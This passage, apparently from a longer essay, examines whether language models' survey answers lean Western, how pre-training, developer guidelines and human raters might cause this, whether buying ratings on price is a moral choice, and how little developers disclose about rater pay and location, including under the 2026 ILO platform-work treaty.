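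Three studies tested models from more companies. Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2025), in *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion*, asked models to estimate what percentage of people would choose each answer. The other two used a 24-question survey by the Dutch researcher Geert Hofstede, which covers topics such as bosses, free time and national pride. Luther and Brown (2025), in *The American Ghost in the Machine*, compared the models' default answers with results from six countries. Sukiennik, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM*, told each model to answer as an average person from each of 20 countries, so they measured how well it could imitate people there.

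| Study | Models | Closest match | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Durmus and colleagues | One from Anthropic | United States, Canada, Australia, some European and South American countries | Asking in Russian, Chinese or Turkish did not bring answers closer to speakers of those languages |
| Tao and colleagues | Five from OpenAI | English-speaking and Protestant European countries; Finland for GPT-4o | Models differed widely on tradition and religion |
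| Liu and colleagues (66 countries) | Eight, including GPT-5 | United States and Chile for DeepSeek-R1 | Slovakia and Mongolia also matched well |
| Luther and Brown | Eight, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 | United States for five of the eight | Llama 3.1 and GPT-4 were closest to Iran; Mistral Large matched no country |
| Sukiennik and colleagues | Five American, five Chinese | United States by a wide margin | Before adjustment, answers for all countries sat near a global middle |

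The overall tendency is hard to dismiss because it appears with different questions, models and measures. On Tao and colleagues' map, GPT-4o was 0.20 from Finland, 3.95 from Ghana and 4.10 from Jordan. But a model can be closest to Americans and still answer very differently from them. When Durmus and colleagues asked whether a good democracy or a strong economy matters more, their model gave "a strong economy" a probability of 1.35%, while 41.2% of Americans and 83.08% of Russians chose it. The model also called sex between unmarried adults unacceptable 0.8% of the time, compared with about 31% for both Americans and Russians. A model that faithfully copied American raters' opinions would not be this one-sided. Training could have exaggerated a majority view, or Anthropic's instructions could have discouraged moral judgements.

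The exceptions are a reason not to treat resemblance as evidence of origin. Luther and Brown found that GPT-4's answers were closest to Iran's, but few people would conclude that Iranians had trained it. They compared only six countries, so the result means only that GPT-4 was closer to Iran than to China, France, India, Japan or the United States. Llama 3.1 was also close to India and France. Similarly, a model's answers could resemble Filipinos' even if it had no Filipino raters.

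The results for Chinese models make the developer's nationality a doubtful explanation too. Of the eight models Luther and Brown tested, DeepSeek's were the furthest from China's survey results, and DeepSeek V3.1 was the closest to those of the United States. In the test by Sukiennik and colleagues, Chinese models imitated Americans better than American models did. Chinese companies may have trained their models on much the same English text as American companies used, or on answers written by American models. Liu and colleagues' experiments with Democratic and Republican survey answers showed that one model can pass its leaning to another even through mathematics problems.

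Survey tests usually leave out the countries where vendors have hired the most raters. India appears in several, and Sukiennik and colleagues include the Philippines and Bangladesh, the two most common nationalities in OpenAI's survey of its InstructGPT contractors. Models imitated Filipinos about as well as they imitated the French, but they imitated Bangladeshis worst of all 20 nationalities. *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (2026) includes Kenya among 13 countries and tests whether naming a country in the prompt brings the answers of newer models, such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, closer to that country's. A close match to Kenyans after such a prompt would show that the model has some information about Kenyan opinion, but not that Kenyan raters had influenced its usual answers.

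Studies disagree on how much the language of the questions matters. Durmus and colleagues found that translating the questions did little, while Liu, Kaneko and Chu found that asking in a country's own language usually brought answers closer to its people's. When they asked in Chinese instead of English, the average match with China rose from 0.8124 to 0.8365 on a scale from 0 to 1. The two groups used different models and measured opinions differently. A user in Manila who writes in English may therefore get a more American answer than she would in her own language, whoever rated the model.

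None of these tests covers the kind of advice the son wanted. Tao and colleagues warn that a model's survey answers may not predict its behaviour in ordinary conversations. People in different countries also disagree less over everyday chatbot replies than over direct questions about values, and assistants may show the same gap.

### Why the words and the opinions might differ

It is doubtful that ChatGPT sounds Nigerian. When a linguist asked ChatGPT-4 to rewrite an academic abstract in Nigerian English, it produced an exaggerated version full of features from Nigerian Pidgin. Another linguist found that it slipped back into American English when he asked for British. Ugwuanyi, who reports both cases, sees them as signs that models treat one kind of English as standard. If ChatGPT really did sound Nigerian while answering surveys like a Finn, something in training must have passed on raters'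 style but not their opinions. But this apparent conflict may mostly come from mistaking formal English for African English. That would still leave unexplained why the opinions are Western.

**Pre-training text** is the simplest explanation. English and American sources make up much of the web, and a model that learns to continue such text will learn the opinions in it. Sukiennik and colleagues found that models imitated a country better if its language had a larger share of web content, and also if it had a larger economy. The United States is so far ahead on both measures that it accounts for much of the pattern, and its figure for web content includes English text from other countries.

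The best evidence that pre-training has a lasting effect comes from Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*. They had reward models score every word in their vocabulary as an answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" A reward model built on Google's Gemma gave its highest scores to versions of "Love", and one built on Llama gave them to versions of "Freedom", even though the same developer had trained both on the same preference labels. Across ten reward models and 27 positive questions of this kind, those built on Llama ranked words about freedom, success and ability higher, while those built on Gemma ranked words about love, family and friendship higher. On 27 negative questions, such as what the worst thing ever is, the pattern reversed.

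Christian and colleagues found the same difference in the underlying models before any preference training, and it persisted when they trained their own reward models on identical data. If it extends from single words to whole answers, the same raters' verdicts on the son and his mother could produce a reward model that favours independence when built on Llama and family ties when built on Gemma. Both model families come from American companies, however, so the experiment is better at explaining why models differ from one another than why nearly all of them lean towards the West.

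**The buyer's instructions** could add their own bias. *Whose Norms?* (2026) tested whether models side with a person's own preferences or with the norms of the surrounding culture, roughly the son's dilemma. Post-training made Llama noticeably more willing to put the person's preferences first and Qwen slightly more so, while DeepSeek's and Mistral's models became more inclined to follow cultural norms. Companies write different guidelines, so these differences would be expected if guidelines set the values, but they would also be expected if each company had hired different raters.

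Instructions don't always produce the intended values, though. Durmus and colleagues tested a model that Anthropic had trained partly on written principles, including some that encouraged it to consider perspectives from outside the United States. Its answers were still closest to those of Americans and people in similar countries.

**Raters chosen for agreement** could produce Western opinions even if none of them lived in the West. OpenAI tested its candidates on how well they matched its researchers' judgements, and raters in several countries have described guessing what the client wants. A rater in Manila may know what an American company thinks about abortion and answer accordingly. She is less likely to have received a rule on contractions, so she may follow her own habits there. Of the three explanations, only this one would give a model its raters' word choice and its client's opinions.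 It would also fit the little that is public about OpenAI, whose InstructGPT contractors included many Filipinos and Bangladeshis. People in both countries give fairly traditional answers to the surveys behind Tao and colleagues' map, but GPT-3.5 came out more secular than GPT-3. Tao and colleagues suggest that human feedback contributed to the change. But the two models also differed in other ways, and raters may rarely have seen a question about religion.

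Ugwuanyi doubts that style is exempt from this control. He argues that buyers tell raters to reward correctness and consistency, which pushes them towards standard English whatever they speak at home. If he is right, careful screening would remove the influence of raters' own dialects as well as their opinions.

In the Anthropic study, Durmus and colleagues varied how much preference training the model received and, to their surprise, found no strong effect on whose opinions it resembled. This may be only weak evidence against rater influence, because Anthropic's raters were mainly North Americans, roughly matched to the US census, and most of the pre-training text was English. If the text and the raters both leaned towards the United States, more training by those raters would have changed little. The experiment would be far more informative with raters from Kenya.

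### Tests that could separate the causes

Each explanation predicts something different when researchers change one ingredient and keep the others the same.

| Experiment | If pre-training text is the cause | If the buyer's instructions are the cause | If screened raters guess the buyer's view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give the survey to the base model and again after each stage | Western answers from the start | Answers become Western in post-training | Answers become Western in post-training |
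| Same labels, different base models | Answers differ | Answers stay alike | Answers stay alike |
| Same raters and base model, different guidelines | Little change | Answers follow the guidelines | Answers follow the guidelines |
| Same guidelines and base model, raters from two countries, with and without screening | Little change | Little change | Countries differ only without screening |

Researchers have already started on the first two. *The Limits of Simulated Societies* (2026) gives an open model questions from the World Values Survey at four points: as a base model, after imitation training, after preference learning and after a final stage of reinforcement learning. According to its subtitle, post-training and survey fine-tuning "erase cross-cultural variance". That suggests a model may lose other countries' opinions in post-training even if no rater argues for American ones. The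 study asks models to play particular people from 12 countries, so it tests how well they can represent others more than what they answer by default. Christian and colleagues' experiment covers the second row, for reward models.

Only the last row tests whether it matters where raters live. Chooi asks for almost exactly this experiment, with identical base models, the same imitation training and raters from different English-speaking countries. A researcher could refine it by raising the Kenyan raters' share of the labels step by step, as Liu and colleagues did with Democratic and Republican survey answers. A steady change in the model's advice as that share rose would be much less likely to be a coincidence than a difference between two models.

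Liu and colleagues also found that a finished model's survey score doesn't always show how its opinions developed. Some models started neutral and ended up Republican, while others leaned Republican throughout. A prompt designed to override their opinions changed 10% of the first group's answers but only 2% of the second group's. Testers of released models could therefore also measure how easily an answer changes, which may help show whether the model learned it early or late.

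An outsider could run a smaller test now without a company's cooperation. Remotasks withdrew from Kenya in 2024 but kept its workers in the Philippines. Chooi proposes repeating the Llama comparison with samples of Kenyan and Philippine English that linguists have already collected. If raters leave traces, Llama 3.1 should have drifted away from Kenyan English but not from Philippine English. New Zealand English could serve as a further check, since the country probably supplied few raters. The samples would have to match in genre, or the test would again fail to separate formality from nationality.

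## Is buying ratings by price a choice of values?

A company that hired raters in Nairobi because they cost less might say that it chose a price and no values at all. Critics answer that in choosing the price it chose the values too. Their argument has three premises:

1. Different rater pools would give different models, and the differences would matter morally.
2. The buyer could have hired a different pool.
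3. Choosing between options with different moral results is a moral choice, whatever the motive.

If all three premises are true, a buyer who picked a pool of raters by price made a moral choice. Premise 1 is mostly empirical, although evidence alone can't settle which differences matter morally. Premise 2 is empirical, and premise 3 is philosophical.

### How well the premises hold

The evidence for premise 1 is indirect, because nobody has published an experiment that trained the same base model on ratings from two countries. The premise is most plausible for demonstrations and for judgements about religion or sexuality, on which raters in different regions disagreed most. It is least plausible for comparisons of everyday advice, where national samples in five countries chose much the same answers. The argument may therefore apply to only some purchases.

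Whether an assistant writes "it is" or "it's" hardly matters morally, but its advice to the son whose mother wants him home does. An assistant that steers thousands of sons towards duty differs morally from one that steers them towards independence, even if we don't know which is right.

Premise 2 is easier to support. Platforms that advertise the same kind of rating work can differ about fourfold in pay, so buyers have options. But the law may limit their choice of people by stopping them from hiring by demographic criteria, as OpenAI said happened with InstructGPT.

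The motive doesn't matter in premise 3. For example, if a city runs its only night bus along the cheapest route, and that route misses the district where most hospital cleaners live, the planners have decided who has to walk home, even if they thought only about fuel. Their decision wasn't necessarily wrong, since a longer route might have meant no night bus at all.

By the same reasoning, many technical decisions are choices of values, including the choice of training algorithm. Developers should examine each decision in proportion to how much it can change a model's values, rather than reject the reasoning because it applies so widely. Based on the evidence from Bhatia and colleagues, the algorithm may deserve more attention than the raters' country.

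### What the raters are there to do

Even if buying ratings by price is a moral choice, it may be a good one. Coyne argues that the right way to select raters depends on whether their role is to extend the designers' judgement, supply evidence or exercise authority.

Raters extend the designers' judgement when they answer as the designers would have with more time. In that case, the designers may overrule them freely, and the pool need not be representative. A cheap pool is as good as an expensive one if it reproduces the designers' judgements equally well, but the buyer has to check this subject by subject. A rater who just met OpenAI's 75% cut-off for InstructGPT by disagreeing on a random quarter of the test would mostly add random error, while one who got the same score by disagreeing only about family and religion would bias the labels on those subjects.

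Raters supply evidence when they know something that the designers don't. On a question of fact, such as the correct dose of a drug, price is an acceptable guide only among raters who know equally much. Hiring more people can partly make up for less knowledge. Condorcet's jury theorem, an eighteenth-century result about voting, says that a majority is right more often than its members if they judge independently and each is right more than half the time. Below half, the effect reverses:

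| Each rater is right | Majority of 11 is right | Majority of 101 is right |
|---|---|---|
| 60% of the time | 75% of the time | 98% of the time |
| 45% of the time | 37% of the time | 16% of the time |

A buyer who spends its savings on extra raters therefore needs to know which row applies to it. High pay doesn't guarantee the upper row, as Wen and colleagues' experiments with well-paid raters showed.

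Raters' judgments can also be evidence of what a community thinks, for example about which words are offensive. In that case, the raters should belong to that community or know it well. Raters in Nairobi may tell a buyer a good deal about what Kenyan users find offensive and much less about what Texans do, so the cheaper pool is sometimes the better one. Coyne adds that such a buyer shouldn't score raters against gold labels or against one another, and should record how their answers split, not just the majority's answer. The buyer wants to know how raters disagree, and checks like those Gonzalo faced when he judged hate speech would hide that.

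Raters have authority when designers must follow their decision because of who the raters are, whether or not the decision is right. Coyne doubts that a lone rater could have this authority. A group might, if it is a random or representative sample of the population and the developer agrees to follow its decisions. Hiring by price doesn't help meet either condition. High pay wouldn't be enough either, since the well-paid Indian raters Zhang and colleagues hired were mostly men and mostly under 35.

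One objection is that raters can't have authority over a company that employs them. Coyne replies that governments set up independent agencies to supervise the governments themselves. But governments usually protect the members of such agencies from easy dismissal. Many raters have no such protection, and it is hard for them to overrule a company when they may lose their income for disagreeing.

| What the raters do | Coyne's example | Can price decide? |
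|---|---|---|
| Extend the designers' judgement | Should an assistant sound excited or neutral? | Yes, if cheaper raters match the designers equally well |
| Supply evidence about facts | Is its advice on a medicine's dose correct? | Only among raters with the same knowledge |
| Supply evidence about a community | Is it offensive to repeat swear words from popular music? | Only among people who belong to the community or know it well |
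| Exercise authority | Should it say who won the 2020 US election, or decline? | No |

The son's question involves more than one role. Answers A and B differ in tone, which Coyne would mostly leave to the company because it has a legitimate interest in how its product speaks. They also differ about what a son owes his mother, a question on which reasonable people disagree and no independent standard exists. For such questions Coyne accepts either extension, where the company decides for itself and tells its raters, or authority, where it asks a representative group. If the company leaves the decision to the cheapest raters, the result reflects neither its own considered view nor the public's.

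Companies also can't always justify hiring cheap raters by saying that the raters merely extend the company's own judgement. Designers may want whatever their users want, in which case Coyne would have them choose raters who are good at judging what users want. OpenAI took a similar approach with InstructGPT, instructing raters to put themselves in the customer's place in borderline cases. Raters who agreed perfectly with OpenAI's researchers could still have misjudged what customers wanted.

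Confusion about roles can also make it unclear who is responsible. Coyne warns of "responsibility laundering", in which a developer presents its raters as independent experts or representatives while still controlling what they say. If the assistant then gives harmful advice, the raters seem partly to blame, even though the developer had most of the control.

### The case for buying on price

What a developer spends on labels can't go to other work, and a cheaper pool supplies more labels for the same money. In the earlier example, where one pool charged a tenth of the other's price, the cheap pool was more accurate unless it had a shared tilt of more than about one percentage point. The saving can matter a good deal to a small project. *Decoding Alignment* (Chalkidis, 2025) reports that early projects collected between 50,000 and 200,000 comparisons. At the example's prices, 100,000 comparisons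 would cost $50,000 from the cheap pool and $500,000 from the expensive one. According to *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), IBM estimated that its Granite 3 8B model cost about $10 million, including $2 million for post-training and related experiments. The $450,000 difference would have been more than a fifth of that $2 million.

This is a good defence of a cheap pool with a small tilt, but a buyer who hasn't measured its own pool's tilt can't know whether the defence applies.

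Buyers can also defend themselves by pointing to their screening and instructions, which cast doubt on premise 1. If the guidelines settle the values and the screening removes anyone who can't apply them, replacing Kenyans with Americans would change nothing, and buying by price would not be a choice of values. This is probably right for the cases that guidelines cover. But Chalkidis finds that raters kept substantial discretion even after training and screening. Developers want answers to be helpful, harmless and truthful, but rarely explain in detail how to resolve conflicts between these aims. The defence is therefore strong for a buyer with detailed guidelines and weak for one that leaves most of the interpretation to raters, as Anthropic did in 2022.

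A buyer might also say that it didn't choose an effect it didn't foresee. Someone who buys cheap coffee knowing nothing about the plantation hasn't chosen its workers' wages, at least in the ordinary sense of "chosen". This excuse has been harder to use since 2022, when Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that raters' backgrounds could affect some labels. The direction of an effect is still hard to foresee, as the conflicting findings about Chinese raters show, so a buyer can fairly say it didn't know about a particular bias. But it is still responsible for checking whether there is one.

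The moral case for hiring abroad is stronger than critics tend to allow. Rating work brings income to countries with high unemployment, and for some raters, such as Oskarina Fuentes in her early days at Appen, it has compared well with other jobs. Hiring only in the United States would take this income away and leave most of the world out of the data, even though people everywhere use assistants.

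These are good reasons to hire in Kenya, but they don't justify paying as little as possible there. Under OpenAI's contracts with Sama, most of the money never reached the labellers. The argument about voices also depends on raters saying what they think, and fieldwork suggests that many try to give the answer the client wants. But a higher minimum wage, such as Anthropic's $16 an hour, could lead vendors to hire in Ohio instead of Nairobi.

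Finally, no pool of raters is neutral, so a buyer who pays more also makes a choice of values. Well-paid native speakers have biases too, and even within the United States it can matter whom a buyer hires. This is a reason not to treat American raters as the default, but it extends the critics' conclusion to every pool instead of refuting it. Buyers still have to compare the pools, and the cheap one might turn out to be the best.

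### Have developers examined the choice?

A buyer hasn't examined its choice if it doesn't know who rated its model's answers and on what terms, has never compared those raters with another group, and can give no reason for choosing them except price. Outsiders can't easily tell whether this is the case, because a developer could study its raters carefully and not publish the results. A lack of published research is therefore weak evidence that nobody looked.

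AI companies disclose little about how they hire and prepare raters. Chalkidis read the public documents on six model families: OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini and Gemma, Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen. He asked ten questions of each, including how the company hired, selected and prepared its raters, and graded the answers from 0 (no information) to 4 (complete). Only OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had published high-quality information, and only about early models. Their later documents contained much less or none. None of the Qwen documents explained how Alibaba hired or trained raters.

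Even for InstructGPT, the best-documented case, OpenAI only partly examined its choice of raters. It surveyed their nationalities but didn't publish their pay, and the only other group of raters it reported on for comparison came from the same vendors.

Chalkidis calls the later silence "labor obfuscation" because it hides work on which the products depend. He also offers less damning explanations. Developers' reports now focus on reasoning and other new abilities, their methods for collecting human ratings may not have changed enough to be worth describing, and developers increasingly train models on AI-generated text and ratings. That last change could make the question of buying human ratings by price irrelevant for some models. Recent documents from OpenAI and Anthropic don't reveal how the companies use human ratings, or whether they use them at all.

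Wan and colleagues scored 13 companies on 100 criteria in 2025. One criterion covers almost exactly what an outsider would need to know: how the people behind a developer's five largest sources of new human-made data are paid, where they are and what protects them at work. IBM met it. Midjourney, Mistral and xAI met none of the 12 criteria on how companies acquire data, including this one. OpenAI met one of the 12, Anthropic three, and Google and Meta four each.

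The average total score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41, although the researchers had changed the criteria and made some stricter. The index's home page, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), also reports that 30% of the companies contacted agreed to submit a report, down from 74% a year earlier.

Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts*, a more recent review of 13 organizations and more than 150 documents, found the same gap. Developers had published warnings about what AI might do to entry-level jobs, but no research on the risk of worker abuse or on how they source their own labour.

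### What examining the choice would take

A developer could publish its raters' countries, their take-home pay (not the price it pays the vendor) and the share of labels from each group. It could publish all this as totals, without identifying anyone. IBM's score suggests that a developer can disclose its raters' pay and location if it wants to.

Before a large order, a buyer could have two pools judge the same pairs of answers under the same instructions and time limit. Many of the pairs should differ in what they recommend, since pairs that differ only in style reveal little about values. At the earlier example's prices, 1,000 labels from each pool would cost $5,500 in total, and a gap between the pools of more than about 4.4 percentage points would be unlikely to be chance. Lowering that threshold to 2 points would take about 4,800 labels from each pool, for about $26,400 in total. These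 label counts hold only if raters judge independently, so a pool that works from one office would need more.

If the pilot finds a gap, the buyer needs a way to decide which pool is better. It can compare both pools with its own designers' choices on matters of style, and with the right answers on questions of fact. The comparison can't help with a question that calls for authority, because scoring better on a test doesn't make a pool more representative. A third group, hired in the low-wage country on secure contracts, would help show whether the gap came from culture or working conditions.

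Coyne recommends rating each quality separately. A developer could have a cheap, well-screened pool judge tone, doctors judge medical claims, and people in each market judge what is offensive there. This takes more computing, and someone still has to combine the ratings. If one group prefers Answer A for its courtesy and another prefers Answer B for its advice, the developer must decide which matters more. Coyne leaves open whether designers, experts or representatives of the public should make that decision.

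A representative group wouldn't have to produce thousands of labels. In Collective Constitutional AI, members of the public choose written principles, and a model then applies them when it rates answers. Chalkidis describes an experiment in which about 1,000 American adults helped to write such principles. The resulting model was less socially biased on many measures than one trained on Anthropic's own principles, and more likely to respond on contentious subjects. But the participants all lived in the United States. Coyne also points out that a model interprets such principles using what it learned from its original training text.

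### Do any rules require disclosure?

The closest thing to an international rule on this work is Convention No. 193, a labour treaty that the International Labour Organization (ILO), a United Nations agency, adopted on June 12, 2026. Human Rights Watch's *ILO Adopts Landmark Treaty on Gig Work* (2026) describes it as the first global treaty with binding standards for gig work. Digital Watch's *ILO adopts Decent Work in the Platform Economy Convention 2026* lists data work among the jobs the treaty covers.

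De Stefano (2026), a law professor who assisted the workers' side in the negotiations, explains in *The ILO Decent Work in the Platform Economy Convention, 2026 (No. 193)* that the treaty applies to online work, self-employed people and chains of subcontractors. The treaty defines a platform as an organization that uses automated decision-making to organize or facilitate work. This definition probably includes Remotasks but might exclude a vendor like Sama, which employs people in offices.

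The ILO's *Convention concerning decent work in the platform economy* (2026) requires platforms to tell workers about their pay, their terms and the automated systems that monitor them, but it doesn't require anyone to publish where raters live or what they earn. Governments must also protect platforms' commercially sensitive information, which a vendor might argue includes its rates. The treaty binds only countries that ratify it and comes into force 12 months after the second ratification, so it can't be in force anywhere before June 2027.

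The treaty could still affect labels by making raters more secure. A worker could ask for a written explanation of an automated decision that reduced their access to work, and for a review if the platform withheld pay or closed their account. De Stefano argues that a person must carry out this review, although the text requires only "appropriate human involvement". Juan, the Venezuelan whom Workerhub expelled without giving a reason, had no such rights. A rater who had them might be more willing to give an honest answer that the buyer wouldn't like. Pay would change less, because the treaty guarantees the minimum wage only to employees and obliges governments just to consider it for the self-employed. Vendors could go on looking for the cheapest country.

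The European Union's AI Act and California's AB 2013 both require developers to disclose information about their training data, according to AlgeriaTech's *The Most Capable Models Are Now the Most Opaque*. It is unclear whether either law would require a developer to reveal its raters' countries or pay. Partnership on AI finds that recent legislation increasingly concerns information that companies share in private, so a regulator might learn who rated a model's answers while the public does not.
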